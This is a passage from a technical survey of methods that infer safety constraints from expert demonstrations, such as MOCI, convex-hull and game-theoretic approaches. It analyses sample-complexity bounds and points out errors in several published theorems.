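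The method does not include a constraint. Its theory bounds the left-hand side of the equation above, so every action must have some chance of being chosen. The theory therefore doesn't cover actions that the experts never take because they are forbidden. In the two-action example, the method would recover the same reward for all three experts, because the reward depends only on the policy. The guarantees limit the errors in the recovered rewards and in the policies that the same experts would adopt in a new environment. They don't cover safety, and a designer with a new reward would have no constraint to combine it with.

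### Sorting the experts and forbidding states

The method of Shah and colleagues, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), does learn a constraint. It limits the rewards by assuming that there are $K$ types of expert and that each type's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the terrain of each tile. Nobody labels the trajectories by type. The constraint is a set $C$ of forbidden states, and an expert of type $k$ produces a trajectory $\xi$ with probability

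$$P(\xi\mid C,w_k)=\frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z(C,w_k)}\ \text{ if } \xi \text{ avoids } C,\qquad 0\ \text{ otherwise},$$

where $R_k(\xi)$ is the trajectory's total reward under the weights $w_k$, and $Z$ adds up $e^{R_k}$ over all trajectories that avoid $C$. Experts therefore favour trajectories with high rewards but don't always choose the best one.

The learner looks for the weights, the share of each type and the forbidden states that make the data most likely. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the hidden labels and refitting the model:

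1. For each trajectory, calculate the probability that each type produced it under the current model.
2. Update the share of each type. Then adjust its reward weights so that the feature totals the model predicts move closer to those of the trajectories that probably belong to it.
3. Go through the states that no expert visited and forbid the one that raises the likelihood of the data most. Keep adding states until the gain falls below a set threshold.

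A short calculation shows why the third step depends on the reward estimates. Suppose there is one type of expert, and the model gives a probability $p$ that a trajectory crosses a certain unvisited state. Forbidding the state removes a fraction $p$ of $Z$ and leaves the demonstrated trajectories allowed. Each of them becomes $1/(1-p)$ times as likely, so the average log-likelihood rises by

$$-\log(1-p).$$

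If the commuter's other trips suggest that she would drive through the yard with probability 0.9, the gain from forbidding it is 2.3. If she likes long routes and would drive through it with probability 0.04, the gain is 0.04. Shah and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05 in one of their experiments. With that threshold, the learner forbids the yard in the first case but not in the second.

The formula also shows how false constraints arise. Forbidding an unvisited state never makes the data less likely, so only the threshold stops the learner from forbidding safe states that no demonstration visits. With a threshold of 0.05, the learner forbids any unvisited state that more than about 4.9% of trajectories would cross under the model. If experts cross a safe state 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 trajectories crosses it, in which case the learner forbids it.

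This fits the false constraints that MOCI inferred on the 6×6 grid with the grass-lovers and rock-lovers, although it found both types' main preferences. In further tests, MOCI wrongly forbade a smaller share of safe states as the number of demonstrations grew, and a slightly larger share on larger grids when the number of trajectories stayed at 20.

More demonstrations can't correct a reward model that lacks a feature the experts care about. If experts avoid a safe tile because it is noisy, and noise is not among the features, the model keeps predicting visits that don't happen, and the learner wrongly infers that the tile is forbidden. Missing a real hazard is more dangerous. If a hazard lies where no expert had a reason to go, $p$ is small and the hazard stays allowed, so a learner with a new reward may go through it. Raising the threshold reduces false constraints but makes missed hazards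 more likely. At a threshold of 2, the top of the range that Shah and colleagues consider, the learner with one type forbids only states that the model predicts over 86% of trajectories will cross.

On a 5×5 grid, Shah and colleagues compared MOCI with two earlier methods that take a single known reward. The mean squared error of the constraint was 0.027 for MOCI, 0.25 for maximum likelihood constraint inference, and 0.36 for inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network. If every error is a whole cell, MOCI got less than one of the 25 cells wrong on average, and the maximum likelihood method got about six wrong. MOCI took more than twice as long as the maximum likelihood method but less than a tenth as long as inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

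One would expect the advantage to come from separating the two types of expert, but another of their experiments suggests otherwise. They ran MOCI on mixed data from two types, once with the correct $K=2$ and once with $K=1$, which forces a single reward on everybody. These are averages over 50 sets of demonstrations:

| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the constraint | 0.027 | 0.023 |
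| Share of inferred constraints that were real | 0.857 | 0.869 |
| Share of real constraints found | 0.935 | 0.955 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs (the standard deviation of the error was over 0.03 in both cases). Fitting a reward may still help, but on these grids a single compromise reward identified the forbidden tiles almost as well as two separate ones. The experts in this test differed only in the terrain they preferred, and separate rewards might help more if the experts had different destinations.

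MOCI handles only hard constraints, so it can't represent the two-action example. Shah and colleagues give no safety guarantee. Even with two types, about one in eight of the states MOCI forbade was safe, and it missed nearly one in twenty of the real constraints.

### How errors in the reward affect the constraint

If a learner has to use an estimated reward, it matters how much harm errors in that estimate do. Zhang and colleagues tested this in an appendix, using a single-task method called Counterfactual KKT. The method represents the constraint as a neural network and trains it on two kinds of evidence.

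The learner trains the constraint in two ways. One uses the KKT conditions of the previous section, and the other uses simulated departures from the expert's behavior. For the second, the learner first fits a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations. It then takes stretches of 24 steps, perturbs the expert's actions at random 64 times, and uses the model to predict where each perturbed stretch would lead. If a perturbed stretch would earn more reward than the expert's, including an estimate of later rewards, the learner trains the constraint to mark it as unsafe.

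The detours depend on the reward's value, and the KKT conditions depend on its slope, meaning how fast it changes with the state and action. An estimate of the reward can have accurate values but a very inaccurate slope. For example, adding a ripple of $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a reward changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network, which they fitted in one version to the true reward's values and in another to its values and slopes. The table shows the average number of steps that violated the constraint in an episode of 1,000 steps, over ten runs, on five simulated robots:

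| Robot and constraint | True reward | Fitted to values | Fitted to values and slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, forward speed | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

With values alone, violations rose on every robot. On the half-cheetah and the ant with limited joint speeds, the method did worse than ICSDICE, which had the true reward and averaged 83.0 and 82.3 violations there. Fitting the slopes reduced violations on every robot and closed the gap with the true-reward results on two of them, but the ant with limited joint speeds still had more than four times as many violations as with the true reward. The results vary a lot between runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

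Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method can remain effective with a learned reward if the slopes are right. That is reasonable, but their test is much easier than joint inference. They trained the network on the true reward values and, in the better version, on the true slopes too, which requires already knowing the reward. A learner that has only the experts' behaviour would probably make larger errors, and these would be harder to detect because a wrong reward and a wrong constraint can compensate for each other. Their results here are purely experimental and don't guarantee safety under a learned reward.

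### Keeping the uncertainty about the task cost

A learner can avoid relying on one reward estimate by considering every reward that remains possible. Chou and colleagues do this in their 2020 work on locally optimal demonstrations. The cost of each task has a known form but contains unknown weights $\gamma$, which might determine how much the expert cares about saving energy compared with saving time. The designer supplies a range $\Gamma$ that must contain the true weights. The learner then searches for $\gamma$ together with the constraint parameters $\theta$ and the multipliers in the KKT conditions. If the task cost is a sum of known terms weighted by $\gamma$, its gradient is linear in $\gamma$, so leaving the weights unknown adds few complications to the search. The same weights appear in every task's cost, so what the learner infers about them from one task can help it interpret another.

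A state is guaranteed safe only if it is safe under every $\theta$ that fits the demonstrations with some $\gamma$ in the range. The true $\theta$ still fits, so the guarantee holds without exact knowledge of the task costs, but the guaranteed region is smaller than it would be if they were known exactly.

For example, suppose the cart on a rail has a single forbidden interval, and an expert parks it at 4. The expert's cost is $(x-t)^2$, but the learner knows only that the target $t$ lies between 4.5 and 6. The slope of the cost at 4 is $2(4-t)$, which is negative for every possible target, so moving right would have lowered the cost. The forbidden interval must therefore start at 4, and all positions from 0 to 4 must be safe. The learner would reach the same conclusion if it knew the target exactly.

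If the target could lie anywhere between 3.5 and 6, the expert may have wanted to park at 4. The forbidden interval could then be anywhere that doesn't contain 4, including between 1 and 3. The learner can therefore certify only position 4 as safe, so slightly widening the range of possible targets has removed almost the whole guaranteed region.

The range also has to exclude a task cost of zero. Under zero cost, any safe demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions with all multipliers equal to zero, so it provides no information beyond the fact that it is safe. Ordinary IRL has the same ambiguity, because a reward of zero everywhere can explain any behaviour.

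Lindner and colleagues point out that the method doesn't apply to CMDPs in general. The designer doesn't have to specify the form of the constraint, because the learner can extend a form step by step until it fits the demonstrations. But the method needs the dynamics, and its guarantee assumes that the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions exactly. These requirements are reasonable for a robot whose engineers know what its operators might be trying to minimise. For drivers at a junction, a designer would need a family of cost functions broad enough to contain every driver's real aims and narrow enough that a detour is still evidence of a constraint. If a driver stays off a street so as not to meet a friend who lives there, and the cost functions have no term for that, the learner may infer a constraint that doesn't exist.

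## How many distinct tasks are needed

More demonstrations help all four approaches, but the number needed depends on the designer's goal. A designer may want only safety, a learner that loses no reward on new tasks, or the constraint itself, perhaps to reuse it on another robot. The convex-hull method needs only one safe demonstration for safety. The other two goals require more, and the published counts range from a handful to billions, partly because some of the bounds contain mistakes.

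### Losing no reward when the experts are perfect

In the three-action example, the true safe set has four corners, and each of the four experts is at one of them. A learner that uses the hull loses no reward on a new task if it has already seen an expert at the corner best for that task. Lindner and colleagues use this observation in their Theorem 3 to count how many tasks are needed. They assume that rewards are linear in the features, every expert is optimal, and the experts' rewards and the new reward are independent draws from one distribution.

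Let $p_v$ be the probability that a random task has its best policy at corner $v$. The learner can lose reward only if the new task needs some corner $v$ and none of the $k$ demonstrations was there, so

$$P(\text{regret}>0)\le\sum_v p_v(1-p_v)^k.$$

The learner will probably miss a rare corner, but a new task will rarely need it. To keep the sum below a failure chance $\delta$ with $N$ corners, it is enough to keep each term below $\delta/N$. Terms with $p_v\le\delta/N$ are already that small. For the others, Lindner and colleagues drop the first factor and replace $p_v$ in the second by $\delta/N$, which gives

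$$k\ge\frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)}.$$

With four corners and a 5% failure chance, this comes to 349 demonstrations.

Most of these are unnecessary, because the proof treats a corner as certain to be needed and at the same time as very unlikely to have been seen. Keeping both factors gives a better bound. Since $(1-p)^k\le e^{-pk}$, each term is at most $p\,e^{-pk}$, which is largest at $p=1/k$, where it equals $1/(ek)$. The whole sum is then at most $N/(ek)$, and it is enough to have

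$$k\ge\frac{N}{e\,\delta}.$$

For the same example this gives 30. The exact worst case is 22, when three of the corners each have a probability of about 1/23 and the fourth has the rest. If all four are equally likely, 11 demonstrations are enough, because $0.75^{11}$ is just under 0.05. The gap between the two bounds widens as the number of corners grows:

| Corners | Theorem 3 as printed | $N/(e\delta)$ | Equally likely corners |
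|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 349 | 30 | 11 |
| 100 | about 15,200 | 736 | 299 |

These figures are averages over both the demonstrations and the new task. A designer who will collect data once and then run many tasks may instead want a 95% chance of having seen every corner. With four equally likely corners, that takes 16 demonstrations.

If several policies are equally good for an expert, the expert need not choose a corner. Lindner and colleagues regard this as an artefact of assuming perfect experts and suggest adding a little noise to the rewards. Their version of the theorem for feature expectations estimated from trajectories allows a small regret $\epsilon$ and requires 810 demonstrations in the four-corner case. Its count of trajectories per demonstration relies on the same faulty step as their Theorem 5.

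### How many corners there are

A designer needs to know $N$ to use either bound. Lindner and colleagues say that the number of corners is typically on the order of $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$, where $n$ is the number of constraints and $d$ the number of features. In the three-action example, $n=1$, so the formula gives 1, but there are four corners. With no constraint, it gives 0, but the triangle of possible policies has three corners.

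The formula leaves out the limits that come from the environment. Action probabilities can't be negative, and this creates flat sides just as the safety constraint does. The example has three such sides and one from the safety constraint, so it has four corners. The safe occupancy measures of a finite environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions form a polytope with up to $|S||A|+n$ sides. The formula is defensible as a statement about growth as constraints are added to a fixed environment, but it doesn't give a number to put into Theorem 3.

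The number of corners can be enormous. Without constraints, every policy that picks one fixed action in each state is a corner, provided the agent can reach all the states whatever it does. A 10×10 grid with five actions then has $5^{100}$ corners, or about $8\times10^{69}$. In a continuous environment, the set of possible feature expectations may be curved, with infinitely many corners, and the theorem then gives no count.

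Only corners that are optimal for some task matter. If every task is one of ten types, then $N$ is at most 10 and 74 demonstrations are enough for a 5% failure chance, however large the environment is. The argument also holds for nonlinear rewards, because an optimal expert on the same task has already shown a best policy. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends mainly on how varied the tasks are, which a designer can often estimate better than the number of corners.

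The same kind of calculation applies to joint inference, where Shah and colleagues' learner may forbid a safe tile that no demonstration crosses. If 5% of trajectories cross the tile, it takes 59 demonstrations to reduce the chance that none of them crosses it to 5%.

### Noisy experts never reach a corner

Real experts are not perfect, so Lindner and colleagues also consider experts who choose a safe policy $\pi$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta G_r(\pi)}$. With $\beta=0$ the expert picks safe policies at random, and a larger $\beta$ makes good policies more likely. Theorem 4 states that the chance of any regret is at most $\delta$ once

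$$k\ge\frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-\beta d/(1-\gamma)}\big)}.$$

For $\beta=1$, two features, $\gamma=0.9$ and four corners, this is about 2.1 billion demonstrations. Part of the excess comes from a loose bound on the return. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)=10$, while the proof allows $d/(1-\gamma)=20$. Using 10 would reduce the count to about 97,000. (The last line of the supporting lemma has $d^2$ where its statement has $d$, which would raise the count to about $10^{18}$.)

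The formula also gives strange results as the experts change. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 improves the experts, yet the count rises from 2.1 billion to $10^{18}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the count falls toward zero, which would imply that a learner needs no demonstrations if the experts act at random.

The supporting lemma mistakenly treats a probability density as a probability. There is a continuum of safe policies, so a noisy expert has zero probability of choosing any particular one, including a corner. If the best policy for a new task is a single corner, the hull of any finite number of noisy experts' policies misses it, so the regret is positive with probability one, however many demonstrations there are. The lemma's approach would work if experts chose from a finite list of policies and the bound were divided by the length of the list.

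The theorem's other claim, that expected regret goes to zero, still holds. Noisy experts have some chance of landing near each corner, so the hull gradually approaches every corner. To bring the regret below some $\epsilon$, the learner needs enough demonstrations to include at least one expert whose policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best for the new task. If a random expert has probability $q$ of being that close, the chance that none of $k$ experts is that close is $(1-q)^k$.

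Take experts who choose uniformly from the safe set of the three-action example, and a new task that rewards only C. In terms of $p_A$ and $p_C$, the triangle of all policies has area 1/2, and the constraint cuts off 1/8, which leaves 3/8. Policies with $p_C\ge1-\epsilon$ fill a small triangle of area $\epsilon^2/2$. Therefore

$$q=\frac{\epsilon^2/2}{3/8}=\frac{4\epsilon^2}{3}.$$

When $\beta=0$, the learner needs 224 demonstrations to have a 95% chance that the regret is at most 0.1. For a regret of 0.05 it needs 898, about four times as many. Theorem 4 gives a count of zero in this case.

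### How fast the hull of random points grows

Mathematicians have studied this question for decades using random polytopes, the convex hulls of randomly chosen points. Brunel (2015), in *Uniform Behaviors of Random Polytopes under the Hausdorff Metric*, measures how far such a hull falls short of the full convex set using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between the two sets in any direction. If each direction stands for a reward with a weight vector of length one, this distance equals the worst regret over all such rewards.

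Brunel proves that for points spread evenly over a polytope in $d$ dimensions, the worst regret shrinks as $k^{-1/d}$. The average regret over all directions shrinks at the same rate. Halving the regret took four times as many demonstrations in the three-action example, where $d=2$ because the three probabilities must sum to 1. It takes 16 times as many in four dimensions and 512 times as many in nine. Experts who favour good policies may start from a lower regret, but for any fixed $\beta$ the exponent stays the same, because their density near a corner remains finite.

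The hull's volume can be a misleading measure of progress. The missing volume of a polytope shrinks almost as fast as $1/k$ because most of the polytope lies away from its corners, so in many dimensions the hull can cover nearly all safe policies and still lack the ones that new tasks reward most. *Uniform deviation and moment inequalities for random polytopes with general densities* (2017), a later paper by the same author, weights the missing volume by how often points fall there. This gives the chance that the next expert's behaviour lies outside the hull, which a designer could estimate by holding out some demonstrations. If that chance is low, the hull contains ordinary behaviour, but the regret could still be large.

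Leaving out features may reduce the number of tasks needed by less than one would hope. Brunel also considers points spread evenly over a smooth set in $D$ dimensions when an observer records only $d$ of them. The worst regret then shrinks roughly as $k^{-2/(D+1)}$, which depends on $D$ rather than $d$. Suppose, using the numbers from the driving simulation, that drivers' behaviour filled a smooth nine-dimensional set and the learner kept four features. Halving the regret would take about 32 times as many drivers, the same as with all nine features. If the behaviour itself had only four dimensions, it would take about six times as many.

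The placement of points can matter as much as their number. According to *Best and random approximation of a convex body by a polytope* (2021), the error in volume in $d$ dimensions shrinks as $k^{-2/(d+1)}$ for $k$ random points and as $k^{-2/(d-1)}$ for the $k$ best-placed ones. In three dimensions, ignoring constants, 100 well-placed points give the same error as 10,000 random ones. The gap is even larger for a polytope, because one point at each corner reproduces it exactly.

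These rates are a better guide than Theorem 4, but they describe idealised experts, and their constants depend on the shape of the safe set. *Random approximation of convex bodies in Hausdorff metric* (2024) reports that very little is known about random hulls under the Hausdorff distance, compared with the extensive results on volume. A designer can use the rates to judge how much more data a given improvement would take, but not to predict the regret after, say, 200 demonstrations.

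### Recovering the constraint itself

A threshold on one cost function is a flat boundary in the space of occupancy measures, and experts who reach the threshold have occupancy measures on that boundary. A designer who wants to recover the constraint itself can locate the boundary from enough of these experts, just as two points determine a line and three determine a plane.

Kim and colleagues make this precise in Lemma 3.2, which assumes one optimal expert for each state-action pair, $|S||A|$ in all. No expert may be a mixture of the others, and each must lie in the relative interior of the set of possible occupancy measures, so that every action has some probability in every state. Since saturating experts all have the same cost, the true cost function $c^*$ has zero inner product with the difference between any two of their occupancy measures. The lemma states that $c^*$ is the only vector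 with this property, up to scaling.

This can't be right, because a cost of 1 for every action in every state has the same property. All occupancy measures have the same total, so a constant cost can't distinguish between them. In the three-action example, the occupancy measures of experts 1 and 2 differ by $(0,\,0.5,\,-0.5)$, which has a dot product of zero with both the true cost $(1,0,0)$ and the constant cost $(1,1,1)$.

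The interior condition causes a second problem. An expert who plays every action with some probability can shift its behaviour slightly in any direction the dynamics allow. If some shift raised the reward without raising the cost, the expert would not be optimal. The reward must therefore rise only when the cost does, which makes it a multiple of the cost, apart from terms that have the same total for every policy. Every expert in the lemma would then either seek as much cost as it could get or be indifferent between policies. Their policies would differ only in how they break ties, but the purpose of using many tasks was to find experts with different aims.

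The natural experts of the three-action example don't satisfy the condition, because expert 1 never plays C and expert 2 never plays B. An expert who plays all three actions at the threshold, say with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), is optimal only if B and C have equal rewards. The lemma also requires three experts here, none of them a mixture of the others. But the policies at the threshold form a line segment, and of any three points on a segment, the middle one is a mixture of the outer two.

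A corrected count follows from the flow conditions. An occupancy measure has $|S||A|$ entries, and in a discounted problem there is one flow equation for each state. If the agent can reach every state, the possible occupancy measures therefore fill a set of dimension

$$|S||A|-|S|=|S|\,(|A|-1).$$

A flat boundary that cuts through this set has one dimension fewer than the set, so it takes $|S|(|A|-1)$ saturating experts to determine it. They must be affinely independent, which means that no expert can be written as a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1, even if some are negative. This is a stronger condition than requiring that no expert be a mixture of the others. For example, no corner of a square is a mixture of the other three, but the four corners are not affinely independent because they all lie in one plane, which any three of them determine.

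In the three-action example, the count is $1\times(3-1)=2$. Experts 1 and 2 are enough because they show that B and C must have equal cost. For a 10×10 grid with five actions, the count is 400, while Kim and colleagues give 500. However, their setting uses undiscounted episodes of fixed length. The last step of such an episode leaves the flow unbalanced, so the count can be as high as $|S||A|-1$.

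Even a perfect set of experts doesn't determine a unique cost function. A designer can add a constant to every cost and raise the threshold to match. More generally, a designer can add an amount to the cost of being in a state and subtract its expected discounted value from the cost of the step before. These changes shift every policy's total cost equally, so they make no difference while the dynamics stay the same. They can matter if someone reuses the cost function with other dynamics, because the added and subtracted amounts may no longer cancel.

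The learner also needs to know which side of the boundary is safe. The behavior of experts 1 and 2 fits "play A at most half the time" and "play A at least half the time" equally well. Expert 3, who never plays A, rules out the second constraint, and so does knowing that A has the highest reward on task 1.

This count assumes that there is one constraint and that the learner can tell which experts saturate it. The game-theoretic method can use the known rewards to check which experts do. The convex-hull method can't, so it kept a false limit on C in this example when given demonstrations from the same two experts and a third. If there are several constraints, each needs its own set of saturating experts, although one expert can belong to more than one set.

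Prior knowledge reduces the number of tasks needed much more than extra data can. If the cost is linear in $d$ features and the possible feature expectations extend in every direction, $d$ independent saturating experts determine the boundary. The driving simulation has four features, so four drivers per constraint would be enough, instead of hundreds, if their feature expectations were known exactly. Knowing the shape of the unsafe set helps the guaranteed-set approach in the same way. On the rail, for example, two well-chosen tasks would reveal both ends of the interval.

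### Doing well on average

Kim and colleagues analyze the number of tasks statistically and don't regard exact recovery as necessary. They assume that tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, and they aim for good average performance over that distribution. For a candidate constraint $c$, let $V(c)$ be the average extra cost, measured by $c$, that a learner trained under $c$ incurs compared with the expert on the same task. Lemma 3.3 gives the number of tasks needed to estimate $V(c)$ to within $\epsilon$ for every candidate at once.

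The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate and adds up the failure chances. With $|\mathcal F_c|$ candidates and episodes of $T$ steps, it gives

$$K\ge\frac{(2T)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal F_c|}{\delta}.$$

The number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm, so a long list increases the number of tasks needed only slightly. A longer horizon increases it more. For 1,000 candidates, 100 steps, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 21 million tasks.

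Almost all of that comes from a mismatch between the lemma and the theorem that uses it. In the lemma, $\epsilon$ is an error in the total cost of an episode. The proof of Theorem 3.5, which concerns new tasks, treats $\epsilon$ as an error per step, so it adds $\epsilon T$ to the bound where $\epsilon$ would be enough. Requiring only an error of $\epsilon$ per step cancels the factor $T^2$ and reduces the count to 2,120.

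Two smaller corrections raise the task count again. Costs lie between −1 and 1, so the difference between two totals can range over $4T$, but the proof uses $2T$. Correcting the range multiplies the count by four, a factor that the paper's order-of-magnitude notation omits. The theorem also requires accurate estimates when one candidate trains the learner and another measures its cost, but the lemma covers only cases where the same candidate does both. Covering all pairs roughly doubles the logarithm. With both corrections, the count is about 14,000 tasks.

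Those tasks give only a modest guarantee. Theorem 3.5 bounds the average extra cost by $\bar\epsilon T+3\epsilon T$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the hindsight gap of the constraint player, and the average loss of reward by $2\epsilon T$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $T=100$ steps, the learner may on average incur up to 30 more units of cost than the expert and earn up to 20 fewer units of reward, even if the hindsight gap is zero. Reducing these to 3 and 2 takes a hundred times as many tasks, or 1.4 million. The lemma also assumes a finite list of candidate constraints, while the game needs a convex class, which is normally infinite. Kim and colleagues say the lemma is easy to extend to such classes, but the number of tasks needed would still depend on the size of the class.

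The reward half of the theorem requires far fewer tasks than the safety half. The learner can earn less reward than the expert only on tasks where the learned constraint forbids what the expert does. The constraint player may use only candidates that allow every demonstrated expert, so a candidate that forbids more than a tenth of experts remains available after $K$ tasks with probability at most $0.9^K$. With 1,000 candidates, there is less than a 5% chance that any such candidate remains after 94 tasks. Kim and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for this step too, which gives 530 tasks.

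### Choosing the tasks

All the statistical counts above assume that tasks arrive at random. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) compares a learner that chooses its own tasks with one whose tasks are chosen by an adversary. Both learners know each task's own reward but not the part of the reward that all tasks share, such as courtesy towards pedestrians.

If the learner can choose both the environment and the task reward, it needs only about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ demonstrations to find the shared reward to within $\epsilon$, however many states there are. Amin and colleagues prove this with an environment in which a person can either stay in their starting state or leave for a reference state worth zero. The person stays if the shared reward and the task reward for that state add up to more than zero. Each demonstration therefore shows, for every state at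 once, whether the shared reward is above or below a value the learner chose. The learner halves the range of possible values each time, so starting from an interval of −1 to 1, it needs seven demonstrations to bring the error below 0.01.

An adversary can make learning much slower. In this version the learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than $\epsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible shared rewards and acts on its centre. Every mistake rules out one side of a cut through that centre, which shrinks the ellipsoid by at least a fixed proportion. With $d$ unknown numbers, the learner makes at most

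$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes, or 175 for $d=4$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, because the adversary can test one unknown number at a time and always near the middle of its remaining range. The bound counts mistakes and not tasks. An adversary who repeats a familiar task a million times teaches the learner almost nothing, but the learner already knows how to do that task.

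A learner that can choose the task rewards but not the environment falls between these extremes. Amin and colleagues give a bound on its error that is inversely proportional to a diversity score, which measures how much the available policies vary in the direction where they vary least. If all policies agree in some direction, the score is zero and the learner cannot identify the shared part in that direction, whichever rewards it chooses.

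These bounds don't carry over directly to safety constraints, because they assume that tasks share a fixed reward term, and Proposition 2 of Lindner and colleagues shows that such a term can't represent some soft constraints. Choosing the tasks still reduces the number of demonstrations needed. In the three-action example, a designer who can set the experts' rewards gets all four corners from four demonstrations, while random tasks may take 22 for a 95% chance of losing nothing on the next task. If one type of task makes up 1% of the total, it takes 299 random demonstrations to have a 95% chance of seeing it, but a designer who can request it needs only one.

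A thousand copies of experts 1 and 2 produce the same hull as one copy of each, a line segment on which the learner plays A half the time. So the regret on a task that rewards only C stays at 0.5. More trajectories from the same experts make the estimates of their feature expectations more accurate, but they don't enlarge the hull.

Which tasks count as diverse depends on the aim. Expert 4 would always play C whatever the threshold, so its demonstrations don't help locate the threshold, but they do remove the hull's false limit on C. A designer can enlarge the hull by finding safe behaviour that nobody has demonstrated, but locating the boundary requires tasks on which the experts would earn more by crossing it.

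## What the guarantees promise on a new task

Once a learner has inferred a constraint, it receives a reward that nobody demonstrated, and the designer wants to know whether the resulting policy will be safe. All four approaches need the new reward at this point, including the convex-hull method, which needed no rewards during learning. What they guarantee about the policy differs a great deal:

| Approach | New tasks covered | Limit on the cost | Guarantee about reward |
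|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Every reward | The real thresholds, on average over episodes | None for any particular task |
| Game | An average over one distribution of tasks | The expert's expected cost plus an error | Close to the expert's, on average |
| Guaranteed sets | Any task with a route through certified states | The real constraint, at every step | None |
| Likelihood fits | None | None | None |

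Every policy in the hull is safe under any new reward, even an absurd one or one designed to encourage unsafe behavior, because the proof doesn't depend on the reward. But a policy can satisfy this guarantee and still earn no reward. The game's guarantee covers both cost and reward, though only on average, and it compares the learner with an expert who is hypothetical on a new task.

A route that stays inside the guaranteed safe set of Chou and colleagues is always safe, but there may be no such route to the new goal. Likelihood fits, such as the joint inference of Shah and colleagues, return the constraint that best explains the data, but come with no theorem about what happens when a learner optimises a new reward under that constraint. Kim and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier maximum-entropy methods.

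### The average in Theorem 3.5

The guarantee for the game is Theorem 3.5 of Kim and colleagues. It concerns tasks $\tau$ that come independently from one distribution, with known rewards $r^\tau$. The theorem assumes that the true cost $c^*$ belongs to the class of candidates, that the experts' average cost under $c^*$ is at most zero, and that every candidate allows at least one policy. Let $c_1,\dots,c_N$ be the constraints from $N$ rounds of the multi-task game. For a given round's constraint, let $\pi^\tau$ be the policy that earns the most on task $\tau$ while keeping its total cost under that constraint at or below zero. With enough demonstrated tasks, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ some round's constraint satisfies

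$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J(\pi^\tau,c^*)-J(\pi_E^\tau,c^*)\big]\le\bar\epsilon T+3\epsilon T$$

and

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J(\pi^\tau,r^\tau)-J(\pi_E^\tau,r^\tau)\big]\ge-2\epsilon T.$$

The first error term, $\bar\epsilon T$, is the hindsight gap of the constraint player, and more rounds of the game reduce it. The second, $3\epsilon T$, comes from seeing only a sample of the tasks, so only more tasks reduce it. One of the three $\epsilon$ terms covers errors in estimating the average costs, and the other two cover new tasks on which the learned constraint forbids what the expert does.

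The reward part of the guarantee holds for every round. As in the single-task theorem, the safety part holds for at least one round, but which one is unknown. Picking one of the $N$ constraints at random for each new task would again satisfy the bound on average.

The printed proof of the safety half contains a mistake. It requires the learner's cost under its own round's constraint to be no higher than the expert's. This held in the single-task game, where the threshold was the expert's cost. In the multi-task game the threshold is zero and an expert's cost may be well below that, so the learner's cost can be higher.

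The bound can fail even on task 1 of the three-action example, where the expert plays A and B half the time each. Suppose every new task is this same task, so there is no sampling error. The class consists of the true cost $c^*=(0.4,-0.4,-0.4)$, which allows A at most half the time, the cost $\tilde c=(0,-1,-1)$, which allows everything, and their mixtures. If the game starts at $\tilde c$, the learner always plays A. Its cost then exceeds the expert's by 0.4 under $c^*$ and by 0.5 under $\tilde c$, because the expert's own cost under $\tilde c$ is −0.5. The constraint player picks the cost with the largest difference, so it stays at $\tilde c$. The hindsight gap and the theorem's bound both go to zero, but the learner still always plays A, which $c^*$ forbids.

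The argument can be repaired with a small change, in which the constraint player maximises only the learner's cost, choosing among candidates that allow everything the experts did. In the example, the player then compares 0.4 with 0 and picks $c^*$. In general, each round's policy has a cost of at most zero under its own constraint, so the average cost under $c^*$ is at most the hindsight gap plus sampling error. This limit is absolute, not relative to the expert. It requires every demonstrated expert to satisfy $c^*$, because the algorithm discards any candidate that even one expert violates. The theorem assumes only that the experts satisfy $c^*$ on average.

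The learner can be badly unsafe on a rare task even when the bound on the average is correct. We can show this by adding a fourth action, D, to the three-action example. D costs 1, as A does, so a safe policy plays A or D at most half the time in total. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 make up 99% of all tasks and give no reward for D. The remaining 1% reward only D. If the demonstrations come from the first three tasks, neither the experts nor the learner plays D during the game, so the regulariser leaves D's learned cost at zero. The learned costs are a multiple of $(1,-1,-1,0)$. Under these costs, always playing D has a total cost of zero, which is within the limit.

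On the rare task, the learner therefore always plays D and incurs twice the permitted cost. Its cost exceeds the expert's by 0.5 on that task, but by only 0.005 on average over all tasks, which satisfies the theorem's bound for any $\epsilon$ of 0.002 or more. A sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of missing a task this rare. The much larger samples the theorem requires would almost certainly include it but could miss rarer ones.

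A convex-hull learner given the same demonstrations never plays D. It is safe on the rare task but earns nothing, while a safe policy could earn 0.5.

The average also gives no guarantee for a task outside the distribution, such as going straight when the demonstrations contain only turns. Kim and colleagues did not hold out any goals in their maze experiment, so their paper does not directly test the theorem.

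### A safe policy can have bad episodes

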